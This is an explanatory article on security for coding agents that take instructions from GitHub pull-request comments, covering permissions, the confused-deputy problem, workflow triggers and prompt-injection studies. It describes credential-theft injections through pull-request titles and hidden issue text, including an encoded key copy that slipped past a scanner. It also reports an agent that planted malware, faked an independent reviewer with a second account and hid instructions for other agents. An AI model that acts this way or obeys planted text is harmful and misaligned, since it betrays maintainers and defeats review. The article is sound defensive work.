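# Coding agents and pull-request comments: who may instruct an agent that can commit

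## How a review comment becomes a commit

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a repository of source code, edit files, and commit its edits or propose them for others to accept. On GitHub, the largest host of source code, people often give an agent a task by writing a comment. The agent then changes the code using its own permissions, even though the commenter may have no permission to change anything. On a public project, the commenter can be anyone with an account. Running an agent safely on a shared repository depends largely on handling this difference in permissions.

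Coding agents started over 40% of GitHub's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. That share includes changes an agent drafted whatever prompted them, so it only loosely indicates how many agents take instructions from comments. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on agents in live GitHub automation, found roughly 30,300 automation files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, an agent that can run in response to comments or other events.

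### Pull requests, forks and roles

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Developers record each set of edits as a commit and keep parallel lines of work on branches. One branch, called the default branch, holds the version that everyone builds on. Developers push commits to upload them to a branch on GitHub, and merge a branch to add its commits to another.

A pull request is a proposal to merge changes. GitHub's introductory documentation page, *Pull requests*, describes two ways of working with them. In a small team, everyone can usually push to the shared repository, and each person opens pull requests from a branch there. Open-source projects rely more on forks, which are personal copies of a repository. Anyone who can read the original can fork it if its owner allows forking, and can then push to the copy without further permission. A newcomer therefore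 commits to a fork and opens a pull request from it.

Other people then review the proposed changes and comment, either in the general conversation or on a particular line. A reviewer might point out a bug or ask for another test. The author updates the pull request by pushing more commits to the same branch, and eventually somebody with enough permission merges or closes it. Commenting requires far less permission than merging, and on a public repository any account can usually comment.

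GitHub repositories that belong to an organisation have five permission roles: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists what each role allows. For coding agents, the important difference is between Triage and Write. Someone with the Triage role can apply labels, close and reopen pull requests, request reviews and hide other people's comments, but cannot push a commit or merge. Someone with the Write role can do both, and can also edit anyone's comments. For agent security, an outsider is any account without write access, including a trusted volunteer with the Triage role.

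GitHub already lets a reviewer put replacement lines of code in a comment, which somebody else can commit with a click. The same restriction applies here, so only accounts with write access can apply the change. The person who clicks sees the exact lines first, whereas a person using a coding agent approves a request in ordinary words before the code is written.

GitHub also labels every comment with its author's relation to the repository, called the author association. OWNER marks the repository's owner, MEMBER a member of the organisation that owns it, COLLABORATOR someone invited to collaborate on the project, CONTRIBUTOR someone who has committed to the repository before, and NONE someone with no association. These labels are not permissions. A collaborator may hold the Triage role and be unable to push anything, and a single typo fix from years ago is enough to make somebody a contributor.

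### One pull request, four commenters

Suppose an organisation has a public repository for a library that handles uploaded files. A maintainer has opened a pull request from a branch in that repository to rewrite the upload code. "Maintainer" is an informal term for someone who looks after a project. This one has the Write role, which is enough for everything below. Four people, including the maintainer, have commented on the pull request.

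| Commenter | Role | Author association | Can push and merge | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Write | MEMBER | Yes | Rename a confusing function and add a test for empty files |
| Triage collaborator | Triage | COLLABORATOR | No | The file-size check is off by one |
| Past contributor | Public access only | CONTRIBUTOR | No | Replace the file parser with a different design |
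| Stranger | Public access only | NONE | No | Add a new package to support an unusual file format |

The maintainer agrees with the triage collaborator about the size check. She has read the past contributor's redesign but hasn't made up her mind about it. She hasn't seen the stranger's comment, because it arrived after she last loaded the page. The stranger controls the package in question. She now mentions the agent in a new comment and writes "address the review comments".

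She meant her own two requests and the correction to the size check, but she didn't write that. A colleague who sat next to her might guess it, or would ask.

### From the comment to the push

Her request passes through six stages on its way to becoming a commit.

1. She posts the comment. GitHub stores the text along with her account name, her author association and the time. On the page it is one more entry in the conversation, in the same format as the stranger's.

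2. GitHub emits an event, a machine-readable notice that something has happened. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists separate events for comments in the general conversation, for comments on particular lines and for whole reviews. The general-conversation event covers editing and deleting a comment as well as creating one, and automation that listens for it without naming a type will run on all of them. An edit to an old comment can therefore start an agent. GitHub emits the event whoever the author is, so any check on the author has to come afterwards.

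3. An agent starts. In one arrangement the project has written a workflow, a file in the repository that tells GitHub what to run on a temporary machine when a given event occurs. For comment events the workflow file has to exist on the default branch. The workflow acts on the repository with a job token, a short-lived credential that GitHub calls GITHUB_TOKEN, and the token's permissions come from the project's settings and have nothing to do with the commenter's role. The other arrangement is a hosted agent such as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which responds only to people with write access. There the maintainer would see an eyes emoji appear on her comment and then, as GitHub describes it, a "Copilot started work" entry in the timeline with a link to a live session log.

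4. Software gathers text for the model. Everything placed before the model during a run, whoever wrote it, is the context. The maintainer's sentence goes in, and since "address the review comments" is useless without the comments, some or all of those go in too. So may the pull request's title and description, the changed code, and an agent configuration file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which an agent loads as standing instructions.

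5. The model calls tools. A language model only produces text, but where its output has the form of a tool call, the surrounding program carries the call out: it opens a file, replaces some lines or runs the tests. The program adds the result to the context and the model continues from there. This can go round many times, and if the agent has a tool for fetching comments, text that was absent at the start can enter halfway through.

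6. The program commits the edits and pushes them to the pull request's branch. It uses the agent's credential for this. Copilot's commits, according to GitHub, name Copilot as the author and the developer who requested the change as co-author. If the stranger's comment had shaped the edit, the maintainer's name would still be the one on the commit, and a reader would have to follow the link to the session log to find out why the package was there.

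The default branch does not change until somebody merges the pull request, and Copilot can neither approve nor merge one. A project's custom workflow has whatever limits the project gave it. Even before a merge, though, text from a comment has become code in the organisation's own repository, where the stranger could not have pushed it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. For agents on GitHub, Isbarov and colleagues treat the workflow file, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the prompts supplied by the agent's vendor as trusted. They treat pull request titles and descriptions, issue text and the code under review as untrusted.

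Developers have largely solved a similar problem with databases. A website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command lets the visitor write part of the command. The remedy is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model offers no such separation. Its input is a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and its output depends on the whole sequence. Developers can mark the operator's part and train the model to give it priority, which helps. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is a tendency produced by training that no separate mechanism enforces. It can therefore fail on a new comment even if it has held for nearly every comment anyone has tried.

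Isbarov and colleagues describe the leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions planted in a pull request's description. This helps people who rely on an agent with push rights, but it protects them much less than a permission check does. GitHub always refuses a push from a stranger's account, but even if a model ignores the stranger's planted instructions almost every time, the stranger can reword them and post again.

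Review comments are also an unusually awkward case because they are supposed to contain instructions. Developers can train an email summariser not to follow any instructions it finds in an email. An agent that addresses review comments can't work that way, since its job is to follow instructions like the triage collaborator's correction. The stranger's request for a package has the same form and tone, and it needs no trick wording or hidden text. The two requests differ in the commenters' standing with the project, but the model has access to that only if the surrounding software writes it into the context, where it becomes more text. A stranger can also write in a comment that the maintainer has already agreed.

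The damage depends on what the run can access. Microsoft (2026) advises defenders to treat a workflow as high-risk if its agent reads untrusted text from GitHub and can also access secrets, read files or send data out. Being able to push commits adds another way to do harm, even if the run holds no secrets worth stealing.

### Starting a run and being read by it

Restricting who may start a run does not by itself restrict whose text the run reads. The check on who may start the agent is like any other permission check, and tests whether the account that mentioned the agent has write access. In the example, only the maintainer passes. The stranger doesn't need to pass, because the stranger's comment can stay on the page until the maintainer starts a run, and then enter the context with everyone else's.

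CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* distinguishes the event that authorises a run, such as a maintainer applying a trusted label, from the live comments that the run then collects. In that case, the triage user gained control over text consumed by a maintainer-authorised run that could edit, commit and push. Requiring human approval before every run has the same limit. Isbarov and colleagues note that withholding approval blocks their attacks because the agent never starts, but granting it restores the exposure.

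Conversely, a project could let any account start an agent that works from a fixed request and receives no comments. Strangers could then waste the project's computing budget, but they could not steer the agent by writing in the conversation.

What the agent receives after "address the review comments" therefore depends on how somebody configured the software that collects them. If it collects the whole conversation, the model gets all four people's comments, including the redesign that the maintainer was still considering and the package that she had never heard of. If it passes on only comments from accounts with write access, as GitHub does for Copilot, it leaves out the stranger's package but also the triage collaborator's correction, which the maintainer wanted. The agent would then fix the function name and add the test but leave the size check wrong. A user can also change a comment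 while a job is still preparing its prompt, as CodeAnt AI points out. The maintainer meant her own requests and the triage collaborator's, as they stood when she read them. The triage collaborator's comment belongs in that set only because she read it and agreed, and she never recorded her agreement where the software could find it, so neither configuration produces the set she meant.

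## How trust in human contributors differs from trust in an agent

If the maintainer had asked a colleague to address the review comments, the colleague would probably have left the stranger's package out. He would have noticed that someone he didn't know wanted the library to depend on outside code that nobody else had mentioned, and he would have ignored the request or checked with the maintainer. Open-source projects can let anyone comment because the people who act on comments routinely judge which ones to follow.

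### What makes open commenting safe

Between people, a review comment is advice. A stranger's request changes the code only if someone with write access decides to act on it, and that person has her own idea of what the project is for. She can accept half of a suggestion or leave it unanswered for a month.

She also knows something about who is speaking. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, reviewers can judge the author of a pull request by their earlier contributions, their familiarity with that part of the code, and how they respond to questions. People judge commenters in much the same way. A comment also stays on the page under its author's name, so someone whose account shows years of useful work risks their reputation by giving bad advice. People give less weight to comments from new accounts partly because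 their owners have no such reputation to lose.

An agent that treats each comment as a task loses most of this. Only the model decides whether a comment leads to an edit, and a hostile comment tries to influence that decision. The agent may see the commenter's name, but it doesn't know the person. A colleague whom an account has misled once will be wary of it next time, whereas an agent starts each run with whatever text the software gathers, which usually includes no history of the commenter. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* says that most agents "give equal weight to every comment, issue body, and PR description". GitHub Next was introducing a filter that ranks content by its author, so it had a reason to stress the point, but the description fits any setup that pastes in a whole conversation.

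Software can partly restore the human arrangement, in which feedback is advice. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* explains that Copilot's write-access rule lets people leave notes on a pull request without Copilot interpreting the notes as commands.

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls the underlying problem the "confused deputy", after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to files there.

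The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources. It had the user's authority, which it meant to use for the debugging output, and it had the licence, which it meant to use for the statistics. When it asked to open a file it had no way to tell the operating system which of the two it was relying on. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The pull request has the same parts:

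| Tymshare | The pull request |
|---|---|
| A user with no right to change the billing file | A stranger with no right to push |
| A compiler with a licence to write in the system directory | A coding agent with a credential that can push |
| A file name that the user supplies | A comment asking for a package |
| The operating system checks the compiler's licence | GitHub checks the agent's credential |
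| The compiler overwrites the billing records | The agent adds the package to the branch |

Anyone may comment, the agent may push, and GitHub is right to accept a push from a valid credential, so each step is legitimate on its own. But the comment can get the agent to use its permission to do what a stranger wants, and no permission check covers the request and the permission together. The stranger is better placed than Hardy's user, who had to run the compiler himself, because the maintainer starts the agent.

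Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to any file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't just block the billing file by name either, because there were other sensitive files and someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Filters on the wording of comments have a similar weakness, since one that blocked requests for new packages would also block those from the maintainer's friends.

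He also noticed that the code for writing debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler its licence. The same thing can happen to a project whose agent starts out answering questions on pull requests. Letting the agent read every comment is fairly harmless while it can only reply. Once somebody gives it permission to push, the setting for what it reads also determines who can influence the code, even though nobody has changed that setting.

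Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Capabilities help a coding agent only partly. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output at separate points in its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A coding agent reads all four comments and then produces one set of edits, which doesn't reliably show whose request each line answers. A project can limit the damage by giving the run a credential for a single branch, but on that branch the agent still uses the same credential for the stranger's request as for the maintainer's.

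### Giving the agent its own account

Giving the agent its own account and role, like any other contributor, makes its commits easy to find and lets an administrator reduce its permissions without changing anyone else's. But the agent can still use its write access on behalf of a commenter who has none, because GitHub checks that the account may push, but not whose comment led to the push.

An agent is much safer if its account can write only to a fork. A stranger gains little by steering it, since they could have opened a pull request from a fork anyway. The remaining risk is that the proposal arrives under the agent's name, and people may review it less critically than if it had come from the stranger.

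A person's record is some evidence of what their next change will be like, because the same person decides what goes into it. Fifty good pull requests from an agent are evidence that it does decent work when maintainers instruct it, but very little evidence about the fifty-first if a stranger contributed to the instructions.

Reviewers seem to be partly aware of this. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents gave less weight to the author's track record when a pull request was AI-written, and looked instead at the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. For AI-written changes, 29.3% of them gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review, compared with 14.6% for human-written changes. In the example, however, the maintainer is on record as having prompted the agent, so a reviewer who looked her up would be reassured about code she had never asked for.

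### When comments steer people

Comments can sway people too. In 2022 Lasse Collin was maintaining xz, a compression library used across Linux systems, as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending him harmless patches since October 2021. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining in April 2022 that Jia Tan's work was taking too long to merge. In June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Another account, Dennis Ens, offered sympathy about his health and asked why he didn't pass the project on.

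By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer, and by 30 December Jia Tan was merging commits directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in binary test files, which nobody was likely to review closely. It would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer investigating a bug, found it the following month. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports a widespread belief that the accounts that had bullied Collin were sock puppets, or fake identities created for the purpose. The evidence is circumstantial, mainly that their addresses appeared nowhere else.

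So pressure from strangers worked on a person, and the usual safeguards gave little protection. Collin didn't know who was writing to him, and the attacker had spent two years building Jia Tan's good reputation. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight commits with malicious code, among a great many that looked like normal development. Still, the emails only helped persuade Collin to share his access, and never got him to commit anything harmful himself. He shared it eight months after Kumar's first complaint, and another fourteen months passed before the backdoor. The attacker would not have had to wait that long for an agent that acts on every comment.

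In July 2026 an AI agent attempted a faster version of the same thing, in a run that lasted 34.5 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, attacked a real open-source project instead. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's account for the security company Socket, explains that the agent had wrongly concluded that compromising the project would get it into the simulated network. The agent opened a pull request that hid malware behind a genuine-looking bug fix.

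NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, posted a warning that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an engineer who had checked the code and found it clean. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical report, which shows that the model planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would look independent. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

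Demir and the two fake identities were all strangers to the maintainer, and the accounts supporting the malware outnumbered Demir two to one. The dispute was resolved correctly because somebody could set the comments aside and run the code. The case also supports open commenting, since a project that excluded outsiders from its discussions would have blocked the warning along with the fake comments.

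The same agent also tried to recruit coding agents. Gooding reports that it hid an instruction in a GitHub issue, invisible on the page, telling any coding agent that read it to download and run a script. The agent had needed invented identities, emails and an argument that it lost when it tried to influence people, but it thought one hidden instruction might be enough for coding agents.

AISI found no resulting harm, and its conditions were unusual. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in the most serious runs a mistake in the prompt had ruled out the intended solution. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often agents will behave like this, but it does show that fake endorsements have become easy to produce. AISI was uneasy that harm had been only narrowly avoided, in several cases because of "human vigilance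 rather than a technical barrier".

### Reviewing the work or controlling the instructions

One conclusion to draw is that a project should treat an agent like any new contributor. Projects already merge code from people they can't vouch for, after reading it. A reviewer can see that the library doesn't need a new package without working out whose comment led the agent to add it. Reviewing the code also catches the agent's mistakes, which are surely far more common than attacks. The maintainer of the myNetwork project didn't know, or need to know, that he was dealing with an AI.

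The opposing view is that review happens too late and covers too little. If the agent installs the stranger's package to run the tests, the stranger's code may execute before anyone has looked at the changes. The reviewer sees only the finished edits, not the run that produced them. In the example, the reviewer may well be the maintainer, who expects to find roughly what she asked for. Some projects forbid people to approve work they requested, but a small project may have nobody else. Reviewers also have to catch every attempt the stranger makes, however many there are.

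People who rely on review assume that a competent person reads every change before it is merged and checks it for unwanted changes as well as bugs. Those who favor controlling instructions assume that reviewers will sometimes be inattentive, and that an attacker can wait until they are. Researchers have published a lot about agent-written pull requests in 2026, and their work offers some support for both views.

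Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of reviewers said they required more evidence before approving it, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request over remaining doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Some records of actual reviews are consistent with this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones, although those from all five were merged faster.

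These figures cover only changes that were reviewed, and many are not. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, and human participation on only 15.9%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by humans working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Both studies probably understate how much people look at changes, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

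People neglect human-written pull requests too. When Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repositories, people took part in 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by humans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the rate of human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of the gap. The same study found that human comments per thousand lines of code were falling for every kind of pull request.

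How people take part has changed more. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repositories and found that 25.9% of human comments on agent-written ones were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. A count of human comments used to measure oversight would therefore include many instructions to agents.

The clearest sign of strain comes from a company with a "2x" AI mandate, which *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. AI-written changes there drew about 9% more human comments than others. So reviewers gave the agents' work somewhat more attention, even as a growing share of the company's changes received no human review.

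None of this measures whether reviewers would notice the stranger's package. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) observes of earlier studies that a fast merge might mean the reviewer was confident or the review was superficial. Rahman and colleagues describe the most relevant experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, and the maintainer's rewrite of the upload code is not a simple change. These results should lower confidence in what reviewers say about their own caution.

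The evidence favours both controlling who instructs an agent that can push to a shared repository and reviewing the agent's work. Control alone wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who would have been entitled to instruct an agent on xz by the end of 2022, and it doesn't prevent an agent's own errors. But review is weakest on projects with few reviewers. A maintainer working alone, as Collin was, has the most to gain from an agent but the least time to check its work, and so has more reason than a large team to be strict about whose comments it acts on.

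## Tracing how outsiders' text reaches the agent

A project can restrict whose comments its agent acts on only if somebody knows which comments reach the agent and how. A maintainer mentioning the agent in a comment is often only one of several routes. For example, a second agent that labels new issues may read a stranger's text within seconds of it being posted, before any maintainer has seen it.

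### Making the list

To find the routes, go through the repository's automation one workflow at a time and write down five things.

1. The event that starts the workflow. Workflow files sit in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder and name their events near the top. A hosted agent such as Copilot may have no file there, so check its settings as well.

2. Who can cause that event. Answer this for the event itself, and note any check on the author separately. The check is part of the workflow, and somebody may later loosen it without thinking about what it was protecting.

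3. Which fields enter the context, and who can write each one. The prompt template shows what the software inserts at the start, such as a title, a description or the comments. Tools can add more during the run. An agent that can fetch issues can be steered by any issue it opens, and an agent configuration file on the pull request's branch counts as a field too.

4. Which tools and credentials the run holds, including those the task doesn't need. Besides the job token, there is usually a key for the model provider's service.

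5. Where the output appears. Public output gives an attacker somewhere to collect whatever the agent leaks. Another agent may also read it.

### Which events come with secrets

GitHub decides which permissions and secrets a workflow run gets largely based on the event that started it. GitHub (2021) explained that workflows for pull requests from forks get a read-only token and no secrets, to protect public repositories from malicious users. That made it hard to automate simple jobs such as labelling a newcomer's pull request, so GitHub added a second event, `pull_request_target`.

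GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how the `pull_request` and `pull_request_target` events differ. For `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from a trial merge of the proposed changes. An outsider who opens a pull request from a fork can therefore rewrite the workflow, so GitHub withholds secrets from the run. For `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch, which the outsider can't change, so it gives the run secrets and a token with write access.

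| Event | Who can cause it on a public repository | What the run holds |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone | Read-only token, no other secrets |
| `pull_request`, from a branch in the repository | Accounts with write access (a Triage account can reopen one) | The usual token and secrets |
| `pull_request_review_comment` (a comment on a line) | Anyone who can comment | As for `pull_request`, depending on where the branch is |
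| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Token that can write, secrets |
| `issue_comment` (general conversation, on issues and pull requests) | Anyone who can comment | Token that can write, secrets |
| `issues` | Anyone | Token that can write, secrets |

If the table lists a token as writable, the project can reduce its permissions in the workflow file or the settings. But administrators of private repositories can also choose to send secrets and writable tokens to runs from forks, according to RunsOn, a vendor of workflow infrastructure.

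In the row for line comments, GitHub's restriction depends on where the pull request's branch is, not on the commenter's role. The maintainer's pull request in the example comes from a branch in the organisation's own repository, so under these rules a workflow that listens for line comments would start with its full credentials even if the stranger wrote the comment.

GitHub's main worry about `pull_request_target` is that a workflow will download and run a fork's code, for instance to test it, while it has access to the project's secrets. Security people call this a "pwn request", and GitHub says it has caused several supply-chain compromises. From 2 December 2026, GitHub plans to block the event by default in public repositories that have no event policy of their own.

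That policy does not restrict `issue_comment`, the trigger that agents rely on when they take requests from the conversation. *Triggers and Privilege*, a short guide to workflow security from cynarski.dev, rates `issue_comment` and `issues` as high a risk as `pull_request_target`, because anyone can trigger them and the workflow run has access to secrets.

GitHub's advice on `pull_request_target` also offers less protection when the workflow runs an agent. GitHub tells projects that check out a fork's code under this trigger to make sure the workflow only inspects the code as data and never executes it. That rule is sound for ordinary software, but a language model can follow instructions in text it was only supposed to inspect. A workflow that never runs the fork's code can therefore still do what the fork's author wants.

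### The list for the example repository

Suppose the upload library has four workflows. The maintainer knows the coding agent best because she uses it. Someone else on the team added an agent that labels new issues and another that reviews pull requests for security problems. The fourth workflow is an ordinary test suite with no model in it.

| Workflow | Event, and who can cause it | Outsiders' text in the context | Tools and credentials | Where output appears |
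|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | `issue_comment`; anyone, but the workflow then checks that the author has write access | Every comment on the pull request; any issue the agent opens | File editing, a shell, a token that can push, a model key | Commits on the branch, a reply, the run's log |
| Issue labeller | `issues`; anyone | Issue title and body | Labelling, commenting, a shell, a token with the project's default permissions, a model key | Labels, a comment, the log |
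| Security reviewer | `pull_request_target`; anyone | Title, description and changed code | File reading, a shell, a token that can comment, a model key | A review comment, the log |
| Test suite | `pull_request`; anyone with a fork | None, as there is no model | Runs the proposed code; read-only token for forks | Pass or fail, the log |

Of the three, only the coding agent has a check on who may start it. The labeller only needs to read an issue and apply a label, but it also has a shell and the project's default job permissions. If those permissions include pushing, a stranger can open an issue to try to steer a run that has push rights, without waiting for the maintainer.

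The last column also shows how one workflow's output can reach another. If the labeller posts a summary of the stranger's issue, the comment appears under the name of the project's bot. A coding agent that ignores strangers but trusts that bot would then read the stranger's request in the bot's summary. GitHub prevents one version of this, because a comment posted with a workflow's job token doesn't start another workflow. But the comment stays on the page, and the next run that somebody starts can still read it.

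### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) describes attacks that use such routes to steal credentials from three agents that run on GitHub's automation. The security researcher Aonan Guan found the pattern in Anthropic's agent, then confirmed it in the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs hacked machines. Here the attacker uses GitHub both to write to the agent and to read the stolen credentials.

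| Agent | Field that steered it | What it exposed, and where | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic API key and job token, in a pull request comment and the run's log | Rated the severity 9.4 (critical), blocked one command, added security notes to the documentation, paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key, in a public comment on the issue | Accepted the report, paid $1,337 |
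| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue's body | Four credentials, including the job token, in a file that Copilot committed to a pull request | Closed the report as a known issue, reopened it, paid $500 |

Anthropic's action pasted the pull request title directly into the prompt. It put no limit on the model's tools and let the model's process inherit the workflow's environment variables, including the keys. The model ran the attacker's commands, and the action posted the results as though they were a security finding. According to a press report reproduced by ThreatCluster, the attacker can change the title back to something ordinary afterwards. A maintainer who looked at the pull request the next day might not see the instructions the agent had followed.

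Guan got past three further defences in Copilot. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell but left them readable in neighbouring processes. It scanned the agent's commits for credentials, but the scanner checked for recognisable prefixes, so it missed an encoded copy. Its firewall blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub, because the agent pushes code there.

Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Projects that use it therefore have to keep outsiders' text away from it themselves, which requires knowing that a pull request's title can reach the agent. Guan also criticises the fix, because other commands reveal the same information as the blocked one. He recommends allowing an agent to use only listed tools, secrets and network addresses. GitHub called the exposed variables an architectural limitation and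 said it was looking at ways to restrict them.

Guan's post shows that the routes work, but it doesn't measure how often an attempt succeeds. Its evidence for Anthropic's action comes from a repository he set up for the purpose. He also acknowledges that GitHub withholds secrets from fork pull requests by default, so a stranger's pull-request title could extract little through the security reviewer if the example project ran it on `pull_request`. The project opened the route by choosing `pull_request_target`, perhaps because the reviewer couldn't post its comments otherwise.

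### Whether Copilot sees hidden text

The Copilot attack depended on an HTML comment, which is text that web pages don't display. The victim saw an innocent-looking issue and assigned it to Copilot, which received the hidden text too. GitHub says, however, that it filters hidden characters and doesn't pass HTML comments in issues or pull request comments to its cloud agent.

Earlier evidence supports GitHub. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) found that GitHub was already removing HTML comments from issues in August 2025, though text inside another invisible element got through. GitHub also told Guan at first that it couldn't reproduce his attack. But he shows the issue's raw text and the file that Copilot committed, and GitHub eventually reopened the report and paid him. The filter may have stopped working for a while, or may not have covered the path his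 issue took. GitHub's reply, as Guan quotes it, concerns the exposed variables and doesn't mention hidden text.

The filter is also specific to one product, Copilot's cloud agent. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes a similar vulnerability in the Copilot assistant inside Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment. When a user opened a codespace from an issue, the assistant received the issue's description as a prompt, and an attacker could hide instructions in an HTML comment there. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has since patched it. In a post about its hosted agents, GitHub promises only to "attempt to remove" invisible text. A project that uses Copilot's cloud agent can reasonably expect the filter to catch HTML comments, but it shouldn't give the agent more access because of the filter or assume that other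 agents have one.

GitHub keeps outsiders' comments from Copilot, but even a perfect comment filter would not have stopped Guan's text, which was in the body of an issue that somebody with permission assigned to Copilot. The route list should therefore have separate entries for issue bodies and comments, even where the same outsider can write both.

### How often people try it

Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across several vendors' agents. The security company Aikido published an earlier account of prompt injection in GitHub workflows, "PromptPwnd", in December 2025. Such demonstrations don't show how many people attempt these attacks on real projects.

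Nakibly and Babo published the first large count, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, in November 2026. They collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which extended the study back to August 2025 and brought in some comments and reviews, for a total of about 142.7 million items. They also examined the README files, or front-page descriptions, of the two million most-starred repositories.

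The researchers first searched for typical attack phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. So they looked for hidden text instead, using software to extract HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments. The software found hidden text of some kind in 4.9 million items. Two language models, used one after the other, narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent.

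Of those, 60% were boilerplate that GitHub had copied from the project's own templates into a contributor's issue or pull request. People reviewed each of the remaining 5,251 and kept 2,281, about 16 per million items scanned.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request for Copilot to review in Japanese |
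| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | An order not to edit the part a human must fill in |
| Attacks | 43 | A fake note telling a triage agent to let an issue through |

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn another person's agent against that person's interests, whoever wrote it. They found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items, and four more in README files, which were two distinct attacks and their copies.

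The attackers mostly chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 17 targeted agents that triage issues, five targeted agents in build-and-test workflows, and two targeted code-review agents. The other 19 were aimed at any coding agent, but 11 of these were near-identical bait issues that one account filed in its own repositories, telling agents to star and follow the account before fixing anything. Nineteen attacks hit repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the project's workflow files.

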